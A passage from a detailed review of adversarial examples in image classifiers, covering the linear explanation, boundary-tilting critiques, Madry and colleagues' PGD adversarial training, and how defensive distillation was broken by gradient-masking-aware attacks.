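| Ensemble of twelve networks, attack on the whole ensemble | 91.1% | not given |
| Ensemble of twelve networks, attack on one member | 87.9% | not given |
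| Generative model (a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine) | 97.5% | not given |
| Shallow radial basis function (RBF) network | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Larger maxout network, FGSM training | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The linear account explains why training with random noise hardly helped. Random changes mostly cancel, so the training data almost never include a perturbation that lines up with the network's weights. The ensemble result counts against the idea that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, since an attack designed for one network fooled the average of twelve almost as often as an attack designed for all of them. The generative model had learned the digits well, with an error of only 0.88% on unaltered images, but it did no better under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested only one type of generative model and allow that another might resist.

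RBF networks are an informative exception. An RBF unit is far from linear because it responds strongly only near one particular point and hardly at all elsewhere. The RBF network still mislabelled 55.4% of the attacked images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. The paper calls such networks "naturally immune" because they have low confidence when they are fooled, but that overstates their robustness given the error rate. RBF networks also generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper networks with similar units, but every version that was non-linear enough to resist attack had a high error on its own training images.

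The same contrast appeared with images of noise. A linear score becomes more extreme the further an input lies from the training data, so a nearly linear network should give high-confidence predictions on meaningless inputs. A maxout network assigned some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of 10,000 Gaussian noise images. Softmax regression did so for 59.8% of them, and the RBF network for none.

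### Why different models make the same mistake

The linear account also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models. If the loss rises steadily in some direction, a perturbation only needs to point roughly that way and go far enough. Models trained on the same task with similar data should learn similar weights, so a direction that raises the loss of one should raise the loss of the others. Goodfellow and colleagues went further and proposed that networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce, which would explain why different models often choose the same wrong class.

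To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. Among the images that both models got wrong, the softmax classifier chose the maxout network's wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network the figure was 54.3%. (Without the restriction to shared mistakes, the figures were 54.6% and 16.0%, but these mainly reflect how often each model errs.)

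The 30-point gap supports the hypothesis, though 54.3% is far above the 11% that a random choice among the nine wrong digits would give. Some of the agreement probably comes from the shapes of the digits, since almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9 than for a 0. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that a significant share of the transfer was consistent with linear behaviour.

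### The boundary-tilting objection

The most detailed criticism of the linear explanation came from Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They point out that the label changes only if the shift in the linear score outweighs the score itself. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the number of pixels n grows, the score wᵀx grows in proportion to n, just as the shift does. The ratio between them stays constant, so adding pixels doesn't make the label easier to change.

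They checked this with a linear support vector machine (SVM) that separated 3s from 7s, first at the normal size of 28×28 pixels and then on copies enlarged to 200×200. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. The ℓ2 length of the perturbation needed to misclassify 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the larger images have 51 times as many pixels, so the change per pixel was almost the same, at about 0.16 in the small images and 0.155 in the large ones.

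Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later found a growth rate between these two positions. Training usually starts from random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, which keeps the scores about the same size for any number of inputs. The worst-case shift then grows as √n instead of n. An ImageNet photograph of 224×224 pixels has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit, so the same ε would shift the score about 14 times as far.

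Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this rate for a wide class of ReLU networks at the start of training. To test whether it held after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to up to 256×256 pixels by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a network for each size. Vulnerability still grew with √n, although clean accuracy did not change. Strengthening adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually removed it. This may be why Tanay and Griffin saw no growth. They had heavily regularised their SVM, which restricted its weights, and those weights looked like a smooth difference between the average image of a 3 and that of a 7.

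Tanay and Griffin also constructed a case in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images are 100×100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on them gives no weight to the left half and weights the right half evenly. To change the classification, an attacker has to turn the right half through grey to the opposite colour, and the image then does belong to the other class. They admit the example is very artificial, but it refutes the claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions always produces adversarial examples. Whether they occur also depends on the data and the direction of the weights.

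Their own explanation is based on the fact that natural images vary a great deal in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. If a classifier's decision boundary tilts along a direction in which the images hardly vary, nearly every image keeps its label, but the boundary ends up much closer to all of them. In one of the paper's calculations, the variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the images but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical one.

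Overfitting can cause such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on the 3s and 7s with seven levels of regularisation. They measured the angle between each boundary and that of the simplest reasonable classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the nearer average. The angle was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and reached about 83 degrees with weak regularisation. Under strong regularisation, the perturbations were visible and looked like a 3 minus a 7. Under weak regularisation, they were faint and looked like noise, as they do for deep networks on ImageNet.

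This resemblance is the main evidence that boundary tilting affects deep networks, which Tanay and Griffin offer as a hypothesis. The hypothesis does not easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since a boundary that tilts to fit chance features of one training set should not match the boundary of a network trained on other images. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples among images within the natural range of variation, which tilting along directions in which the training images barely vary would not produce.

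### How linear are trained networks?

Experiments can test whether networks behave linearly near real images, and the answer depends on how strictly "linear" is defined. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) found that convolutional networks are close to linear around images in which they recognise an object, but not over larger distances. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces plots in which the decision boundaries of a CIFAR-10 network look roughly straight near randomly chosen images.

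By contrast, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) concluded in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* that their measurements refuted the linear explanation's basic assumption. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and they developed an algorithm that finds every piece along a line between two images. The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many pieces, and more than a line of equal length in a random direction. They recognised that FGSM can work even if the image and its adversarial example lie on different pieces, so they also measured how much the gradient changed along the line. The average error from assuming a constant gradient was more than 250%.

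It shows that the straight-line approximation is not accurate over the whole FGSM step. But the attack can still succeed as long as the loss keeps rising in roughly the same direction.

The same study also found that networks trained to resist attack crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces than standard networks for the same change in the image. They are therefore more linear near the images. This is harder to reconcile with the original account, because if linearity caused the weakness, robust networks should be less linear.

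A linear function can be almost flat, in which case small changes to its input have little effect. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several kinds of adversarial training and gradient penalties, and found that vulnerability depended almost entirely on the average size of the loss gradient, whichever method they used. This fits the 2014 argument that many small effects add up, but it attributes vulnerability to large gradients rather than linearity. Their attacks changed pixels by at most 0.5% of the pixel range, and the linear approximation is likely to be less accurate for larger changes.

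*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) also suggests that linearity plays a narrower role. The study varied the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights, in MNIST networks and attacked them with FGSM. The results did not establish that linearity caused the loss of accuracy, but they clearly linked linearity to the networks' high confidence in their errors.

### Proofs for random networks

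Mathematical support for the linear account comes from networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, consider a network with one output, whose sign gives the class. They scale the input so that its length is √n. With high probability three things then hold, up to constant factors:

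- the output is no larger than about 1
- the gradient of the output has a length of about 1
- the gradient changes by only about 1/√n for each unit of distance

A step of roughly unit length along the gradient is therefore enough to flip the sign, and the gradient stays nearly constant along the step. The step is about 1/√n times as long as the input, which would be around 2% for a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 values. The proof covers smooth units and, under slightly different conditions, ReLUs. Bubeck and colleagues describe it as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis.

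Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extend the one-step result to random convolutional networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth units, and conjecture that it also holds for ReLUs. The size of the perturbation is again on the order of 1/√n times the norm of the input, where n is the input dimension. This is essentially the smallest possible, since even a random linear classifier requires a change of that size.

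These theorems show that common network designs are fragile even before training. But a random network's two classes have no meaning, so the theorems do not explain why training on real images fails to remove the weakness, or why separately trained networks share it.

### The standing of the account in 2025–2026

In 2019, *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* still called linearity the most accepted theory. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* reported that no hypothesis was universally accepted. Gorton and Lewis also found no consensus on the basic mechanism in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025).

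Recent papers, including *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), still cite near-linear behaviour in many dimensions as one cause of adversarial examples. The linear approximation behind FGSM also remains useful for attacks. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses a linear estimate at the original image to choose which wrong class to target, although it acknowledges that the success of many-step attacks shows networks are not entirely linear over the distances that matter. Few researchers now treat linearity as a complete explanation, because it does not predict which directions a trained network will be sensitive to.

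Newer accounts try to fill that gap by looking at how networks represent concepts. Gorton and Lewis argue that a major cause may be superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and changing one disturbs others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that superposition was enough to create adversarial examples in small synthetic models. Models trained on similar data developed similar patterns of overlap, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Stevinson and colleagues present this as an addition to the earlier explanations.

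## Adversarial training as a min-max problem: Madry and colleagues, 2017–2018

Training on FGSM examples left networks open to stronger attacks, and most other early defences did no better. Aleksander Mądry and four colleagues at MIT thought researchers were wrong to build defences against particular attacks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) first states which perturbations a network should withstand, and then derives a training method from that statement. A year later, in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) describe this method as the only defence that researchers considered effective, but they also report large gaps in it.

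### One problem for attack and defence

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues minimise the average loss after an attacker has altered each image:

minimise over θ: ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, S is the set of allowed perturbations, and E is the average over the images x, with labels y, that the classifier will be given. The inner problem, the maximum over δ, is to find the allowed perturbation with the highest loss while the weights stay fixed, which is what an attack does. The outer problem is to find weights that make this worst-case loss small, which is what adversarial training does. FGSM is a one-step attempt at the inner problem.

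Researchers in statistics and optimisation have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. Two groups applied the idea to neural networks in 2015, but both replaced the inner problem with a linear approximation. One of them reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7. Mądry and colleagues point out that this figure can't be right, since an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn every image uniformly grey.

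A small value of ρ would guarantee robustness to every attack within S, including attacks not yet invented. A cross-entropy loss below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) means the correct class has a probability above one half, so it must be the predicted label. If the worst-case loss for an image is below 0.69, no perturbation in S can change its label. Because ρ is the average worst-case loss, it also limits the number of vulnerable images. For example, if ρ is 0.07, at most about one image in ten can have a worst-case loss of 0.69 or more.

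The guarantee covers only changes within S, so a network that withstands every change of up to 8 grey levels may still fail at 9. It also depends on finding the true maximum, which an attack may miss. In the abstract of the 2017 paper, Madry, Makelov and colleagues described a guarantee against "any adversary". In the abstract of the conference version (2018), they promised protection only against a well-defined class of adversaries.

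### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Mądry and colleagues use PGD, which they did not invent, to solve the inner problem. Biggio and colleagues had followed gradients within a limited region in 2013, and Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had repeated FGSM in small steps, which they call the basic iterative method, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Schott and colleagues treat that method and PGD as the same attack. The version Mądry and colleagues train with also starts from a random point near the image.

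For each batch of training images, the procedure is as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered image, and move every value by a step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. If a value is now more than ε from its original, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
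5. Compute the gradient of the loss on the final altered images with respect to the weights, and update the weights as in ordinary training.

With xᵗ for the altered image after t steps and Π for the projection, steps 2 and 3 are

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The paper has x instead of xᵗ inside the gradient, which, taken literally, would reuse the gradient at the original image at every step. The method increases the loss, and "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss.

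On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues train with an attack that takes seven steps of 2 grey levels and may change each pixel value by at most 8. A pixel value of 100 may therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start leaves it at 100 and the gradient is positive at every step. The value rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108, where it stays. Without the projection, it would reach 114. If the random start had put the value at 92, seven steps could raise it only to 106, so the attack can't always cross the whole range.

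PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so a pixel value can also change direction. It might rise to 104 and then fall because changes elsewhere in the image have reversed the sign of its gradient. FGSM computes the gradient only once, so it moves the value straight to 92 or 108.

Mądry and colleagues train the network only on the altered images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and altered images equal weight. Mądry's group runs PGD from one random start for each image in a batch, since the image will get a new start the next time it is used.

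The main drawback is the amount of computation. Every PGD step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Including the weight update, training with seven steps therefore takes eight forward and backward passes, compared with one for ordinary training, and training with 40 steps, as on MNIST, takes 41. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which brought PGD training to ImageNet for the first time, estimates the training time as the ordinary training time multiplied by the number of attack steps. Its ImageNet experiments used 53 machines in parallel, including three spares.

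### How hard is the inner problem?

For a deep network, the loss has many local maxima within the allowed region, and PGD may stop at a poor one. Earlier researchers had concluded that the inner problem was intractable, so they used linear approximations. Mądry and colleagues tested this conclusion by running PGD on the same image from many random starting points.

In sets of 20 PGD runs, the loss rose quickly and levelled off at similar values. Madry and colleagues then ran PGD from 100,000 starting points for five images from each dataset and plotted the final losses, which clustered tightly without outliers. This held for both standard and adversarially trained networks, although the adversarially trained networks had much lower losses.

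The runs ended at different perturbations, about as far apart as random points in the allowed region. On MNIST, that is an ℓ2 distance of roughly 6.9, ignoring the limits on pixel values. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed considerably higher than at a random point. Many different perturbations are therefore almost equally damaging, and an attacker can find one from nearly any starting point.

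Mądry and colleagues conjecture from this that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, will find much higher losses than PGD. They therefore call PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They compare limiting the attacker to gradients with the assumption in cryptography that an attacker has limited computing time. The limit seemed reasonable to them because first-order methods solve the vast majority of optimisation problems in machine learning.

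This evidence is limited because it compares PGD only with itself. If a network's gradients give no useful direction, every run may stall at a similarly low loss, and the results will cluster just as tightly. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist. In slides for the talk *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues call it a "key caveat" that they had checked the attacks only from the first-order perspective.

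Extra starting points also strengthen the attack more than the clustering might suggest. The MNIST network's accuracy under 40-step PGD was 93.2% with one start and 90.4% with 20, a difference of 280 test images. For an image near the decision boundary, a slightly higher loss can be enough to change the predicted label.

### Danskin's theorem and the weight update

The outer problem requires the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights. Training computes this gradient as if the perturbation were fixed, which is not obviously correct because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst.

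A theorem that John Danskin published in 1967 justifies the shortcut under certain conditions. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights exists and varies continuously, and that a single perturbation δ* gives the maximum. Then

∇φ(θ) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

A toy problem with one weight θ, one perturbation δ between −1 and 1, and a loss of θδ illustrates this. When θ is 2, the worst perturbation is δ = 1, and the loss is 2. The worst-case loss for any θ is |θ|, whose slope at 2 is 1. Holding δ at 1 and differentiating θδ with respect to θ gives the same slope, so training correctly lowers θ.

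The toy problem also shows why the attack must be strong. If it had returned δ = 0, the slope would be zero and training would stop. If it had returned δ = −1, training would raise θ and increase the worst-case loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that, in adversarial training generally, a suboptimal solution to the inner problem may give a useless direction for updating the weights.

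Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero and max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, has similar kinks. Madry and colleagues argue that the kinks occupy zero volume, so training will practically never land on one. More general versions of the theorem cover functions with kinks but still require an optimal solution to the inner problem.

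PGD finds only local maxima, which is harder to justify. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region around it, so the update should lower the worst-case loss against an attacker confined to that region. This is a much weaker claim than the original, since the worst perturbation in S may lie outside that region. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concludes that the theorem does not strictly apply, but that adversarial training still gives good robustness in practice, at least to the kind of perturbation used in training.

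When several perturbations are equally bad, one of them may not be enough to find a direction in which the worst-case loss falls, contrary to a corollary stated by Mądry and colleagues. In the toy problem, every δ gives a loss of 0 when θ is 0, so all of them tie. If the attack returns δ = 1, the slope is 1 and training moves θ below zero, which raises the worst-case loss |θ|. The proof of the corollary shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, but this doesn't imply that it falls in the opposite direction.

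*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how, in practice, an update that makes a model less sensitive to one adversarial example can make it more sensitive to others. It also describes a 2023 algorithm, Danskin's Descent Direction, that uses several adversarial examples to estimate a better update direction. Exact ties are probably rare in real networks, but near-ties are probably common, since the 100,000 runs of PGD ended at many different perturbations with almost the same loss.

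The better argument for the method is therefore empirical. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily.

### Capacity and label leaking

No training method can make a network robust if the network is too small to represent a robust classifier. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane. A straight line may separate the points of two classes. But an ℓ∞ budget surrounds each point with a square, and separating all the squares may require a more complicated boundary.

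Madry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST with a network of two convolutional layers, in which small grids of weights called filters slide over the image. The smallest version had 2 filters in the first layer and 4 in the second, followed by 64 hidden units, and they doubled its size repeatedly until it was 16 times as large. Small networks learned to classify digits with ordinary training, but with PGD training they gave every image the same class, which is robust but useless. Larger networks avoided this problem, and the worst-case loss fell as their size grew.

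On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a residual network (ResNet, a standard deep design whose blocks add their output to their input) with a version with layers ten times as wide. The table gives test-set accuracy, with attacks at ε = 8/255.

| Network | Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Unaltered | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
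| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, the extra width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1. On this dataset, added capacity mostly reduced the amount of clean accuracy lost through adversarial training.

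In the table, the wide network trained on FGSM images labels 95.1% of FGSM images correctly but only 90.3% of clean images, and it gets every image wrong under PGD. A network trained the same way on MNIST labels 99.9% of FGSM images correctly, 92.9% of clean images and none under PGD. Anyone who tested these networks only with FGSM would have judged them extremely robust.

Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same pattern on ImageNet, where an FGSM-trained network was 76.6% accurate on clean images and 86.2% to 88.7% accurate on FGSM images. They named it label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation in a single predictable step, so a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues recommended testing with one-step attacks that do not use the correct label. A network they trained without label leaking was 77.3% accurate on clean images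 and 72.0% to 73.4% accurate on attacked ones.

Using the correct label may not be the whole cause, though. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found the effect even when the attack did not use true labels, and argued that it can always occur in networks trained on one-step examples. The paper found that, for some budgets, the gradients at a clean image and at its adversarial version pointed in slightly opposite directions. A step along the clean image's gradient can then lower the loss, so the attack helps the network.

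Mądry and colleagues also attribute label leaking to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces, which a network can overfit. They found that FGSM was a reasonable attack to train with for small budgets, because the loss near the image is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations. This fits the linear explanation of 2014, but the training method that came from that explanation worked poorly for large budgets.

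PGD training also reduced the transfer of adversarial examples between networks. On PGD examples made for one standard CIFAR-10 network, an independently trained copy had an accuracy of 6.6% in the simple design and 0.0% in the wide one. When both copies were PGD-trained, the accuracies were 57.7% and 64.2%. Mądry and colleagues credit both stronger training attacks and greater capacity, but these figures support the claim about capacity only for PGD-trained networks.

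### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The main MNIST network had convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, and 1,024 hidden units. With ordinary training, its accuracy was 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. The table shows how the PGD-trained MNIST network and the wide PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network performed.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
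| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest PGD | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |
| PGD transferred from an independently trained copy | 95.7% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 64.2% (7 steps) |

The Carlini–Wagner loss measures the gap between the score of the correct class and the scores of wrong ones. Attacks using it reduced accuracy slightly less than attacks using the ordinary loss on both datasets, which fits the conjecture that PGD is about as strong as a gradient attack can be. But all the figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and finding a tight bound can take a lot of computation. The strongest MNIST attack runs 100 steps from each of 20 starts, so it computes 2,000 gradients for every image.

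The transfer result depends heavily on the attacker's substitute network. PGD examples made on a standard CIFAR-10 network left the robust network with 86.0% accuracy, close to its clean accuracy, while those made on another PGD-trained network reduced it to 64.2%. An attacker who knows how the defender trained the network therefore does far better by training the substitute the same way.

Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images. On MNIST, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the wide network's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, so it misclassified more than two and a half times as many clean images.

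Mądry and colleagues released their code and invited other researchers to attack the networks, writing in their slides, "Break our model, because we couldn't." The ℓ∞ result on MNIST proved durable. By the time Schott and colleagues wrote in 2018, the best published attack had lowered the network's accuracy only to 88.79%.

### What the MNIST network had learned

Mądry and colleagues inspected the small MNIST network and found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters process one pixel at a time and compute ReLU(αx − β), which is zero unless the pixel value x exceeds a cut-off. If the original value is below the cut-off by more than ε, no allowed perturbation can change the filter's output.

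This works because MNIST pixels are mostly pure black or white. Within a budget of 0.3, a black pixel can rise only from 0 to 0.3 and a white one can fall only from 1 to 0.7, so a cut-off at 0.5 restores both. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues calculated that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8, where a change of 0.3 could carry them across 0.5. They rounded every pixel to black or white before giving the image to an ordinary network, and reported that it was about as robust as the PGD-trained one.

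Schott and colleagues tested the same idea with a wider range of attacks. The table gives accuracy within a fixed budget and, in brackets, the median size of the smallest successful perturbation. The ℓ0 size of a perturbation is the number of pixels it changes.

| | Standard network | Network with black-or-white input | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | 0% (0.08) | 64% (0.34) | 88% (0.34) |
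| ℓ2 up to 1.5 | 8% (1.1) | 3% (0.9) | 35% (1.4) |
| ℓ0 up to 12 pixels | 19% (9) | 38% (11) | 0% (4) |

Under ℓ∞ attacks, rounding provides much of the robustness that PGD training does, though a difference of 24 points is too large to call "similar". Rounding doesn't help on photographs, whose pixel values spread over the whole scale. The MNIST result is weak evidence that PGD training will work as well on other images, because much of the robustness may come from a shortcut that isn't available in other datasets.

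Mądry and colleagues also found that accuracy drops sharply just beyond the training budget of 0.3, and suggest that this is because the network had tuned its thresholds to that exact value. Schott and colleagues measured the network's accuracy as 88% at 0.3 but only 50% at 0.34. The decline on CIFAR-10 was smoother. A network that Schott and colleagues designed had a lower accuracy at 0.3, 77%, but its accuracy did not fall to 50% until 0.44, so a slightly larger budget would have reversed the ranking.

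### The ℓ2 claim

At first, Mądry and colleagues also reported that the MNIST network resisted ℓ2 attacks, with quite good accuracy even against perturbations of length 4.5. That may have looked plausible because, as *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) points out, a perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 8.4. But it reaches that length only if every pixel changes by the full 0.3. An ℓ2 budget of 1.5 lets an attacker turn a black pixel fully white, a change that never occurred in training. The training covers all ℓ2 perturbations only up to a length of 0.3.

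The size of the claim should also have raised suspicion. Goodfellow's closest 4 and 9 are only 2.83 apart, so a perturbation of length 4.5 can change the true class of some digits. Mądry and colleagues noticed that perturbations of this length could confuse a person, but did not at first conclude that the attack must be failing.

Schott and colleagues found that the published curve overstated the network's robustness to ℓ2 perturbations. At a budget of 1.5, the network's accuracy was 88% under their gradient-based ℓ2 attack, a form of PGD, but 37% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already mislabels and gradually moves it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. The median perturbation it found had a length of 1.4, whereas the published curve implied a median of more than 5.

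The thresholds are again the likely cause. A filter's output is constant below its cut-off, so its gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Mądry and colleagues accept this explanation in the revised version of their paper, writing that PGD "significantly overestimates" the network's ℓ2 robustness. They repeated the test with a label-only attack and found the network much weaker than they had thought, but still more robust than a standard one.

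That last point agrees with the table, where 35% is well above 8%. Schott and colleagues go too far when they write that the network's ℓ2 and ℓ0 perturbations are as small as those of undefended networks. The network is less robust to ℓ0 perturbations than the standard one. Changing four pixels is enough to fool it on half the images, compared with nine for the standard network.

None of this breaks the defence in its own threat model, which limits the change to each pixel to 0.3. But it bears on the conjecture about first-order attacks, because PGD runs can all fail on the same network. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence unless a different kind of attack confirms the result.

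Other researchers fooled the network by changing the threat model in ways that would hardly affect a person's judgement. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, kept the total change to each image small instead of limiting the change per pixel to 0.3. Their images had little visible distortion and transferred to the network. Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees before running an iterated FGSM attack, which evaded both the PGD-trained network and their own rounding model. Schott and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network classified the image as a chosen digit with at least 90% confidence, although the images remained unrecognisable.

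### From "within reach" to 46%

Mądry and colleagues wrote in their introduction that secure neural networks "are within reach". In their conclusion they wrote more cautiously that such networks "may be within current reach", and they called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". Their network correctly classified 45.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images when PGD could change each pixel by at most 8 grey levels, a real improvement on the 3.5% that the same network achieved with ordinary training. The failures included images that the network misclassified even without an attack.

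Madry and colleagues expected larger networks to close much of the gap, but their own figures suggest that the obstacle was generalizing to new images. When they widened the CIFAR-10 network, its average loss on the adversarial examples it trained on fell from 1.11 to 0.0218. A misclassified example has a loss of at least 0.69, so the network got at most about 3% of these examples wrong and had almost solved the min-max problem for its training images. Under the same seven-step attack, it still misclassified half of the test images.

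The formula for ρ averages over all the images a classifier will be given, but training can use only a sample of them. With 50,000 training images, the wide network learned to resist attacks on nearly all of them but not on new images. A larger network could fit the training images only slightly better, so later researchers turned to additional data.

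## Broken defences and reliable tests of robustness, 2016–2026

PGD training kept most of its measured robustness when other researchers attacked it. Most other defences of its time did not, mainly because of how their designers had measured robustness. Most white-box attacks follow the gradient, so they fail against a defence that makes the gradient unreliable. The adversarial examples still exist, however, and an attacker can find them with another method. Researchers call this gradient masking.

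### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, is the best-known early case. Distillation was originally a way to train a small network to copy a large one. The large network labels each training image with probabilities, for example 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1, and the small network learns from these "soft labels" instead of the single correct class. In the defensive version, both networks are the same size. Papernot's group hoped that soft labels would prevent the kind of overfitting thought to leave blind spots in a network.

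The method also changes the softmax, the function that converts a network's scores z into probabilities, by dividing every score by a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Both networks train at a high temperature, typically 100, but the second one classifies new images at a temperature of 1.

Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation against an attack that changes a few pixels at a time, and reported that the defence cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 0.5%. On MNIST, the success rate fell steadily as the temperature rose, from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also resisted FGSM.

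The change in temperature explains most of this apparent robustness. During training the softmax divides the scores by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. At test time the softmax no longer divides them. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner measured the sum of the absolute values of the ten scores, which averaged 5.8 in a standard network and 482 in a distilled one.

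Suppose a standard network scores the correct class 8 points above a rival. The rival's probability is then at most e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. In the distilled network the lead would be 800 points, and e⁻⁸⁰⁰ is about 10⁻³⁴⁷. Networks compute with 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent positive values smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the probability and its gradient both round to zero. An attack that computes its loss from these probabilities therefore receives a zero gradient and leaves the image unchanged.

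In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified a standard attack by dividing the scores by the distillation temperature T before the softmax and making two other minor changes. The modified attack made a distilled network assign 96.4% of MNIST images to a chosen wrong class, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Dividing the scores by T did not make the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) effective, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

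### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack that does not depend on the softmax at all. Like the L-BFGS attack, it looks for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the network output a target class t:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

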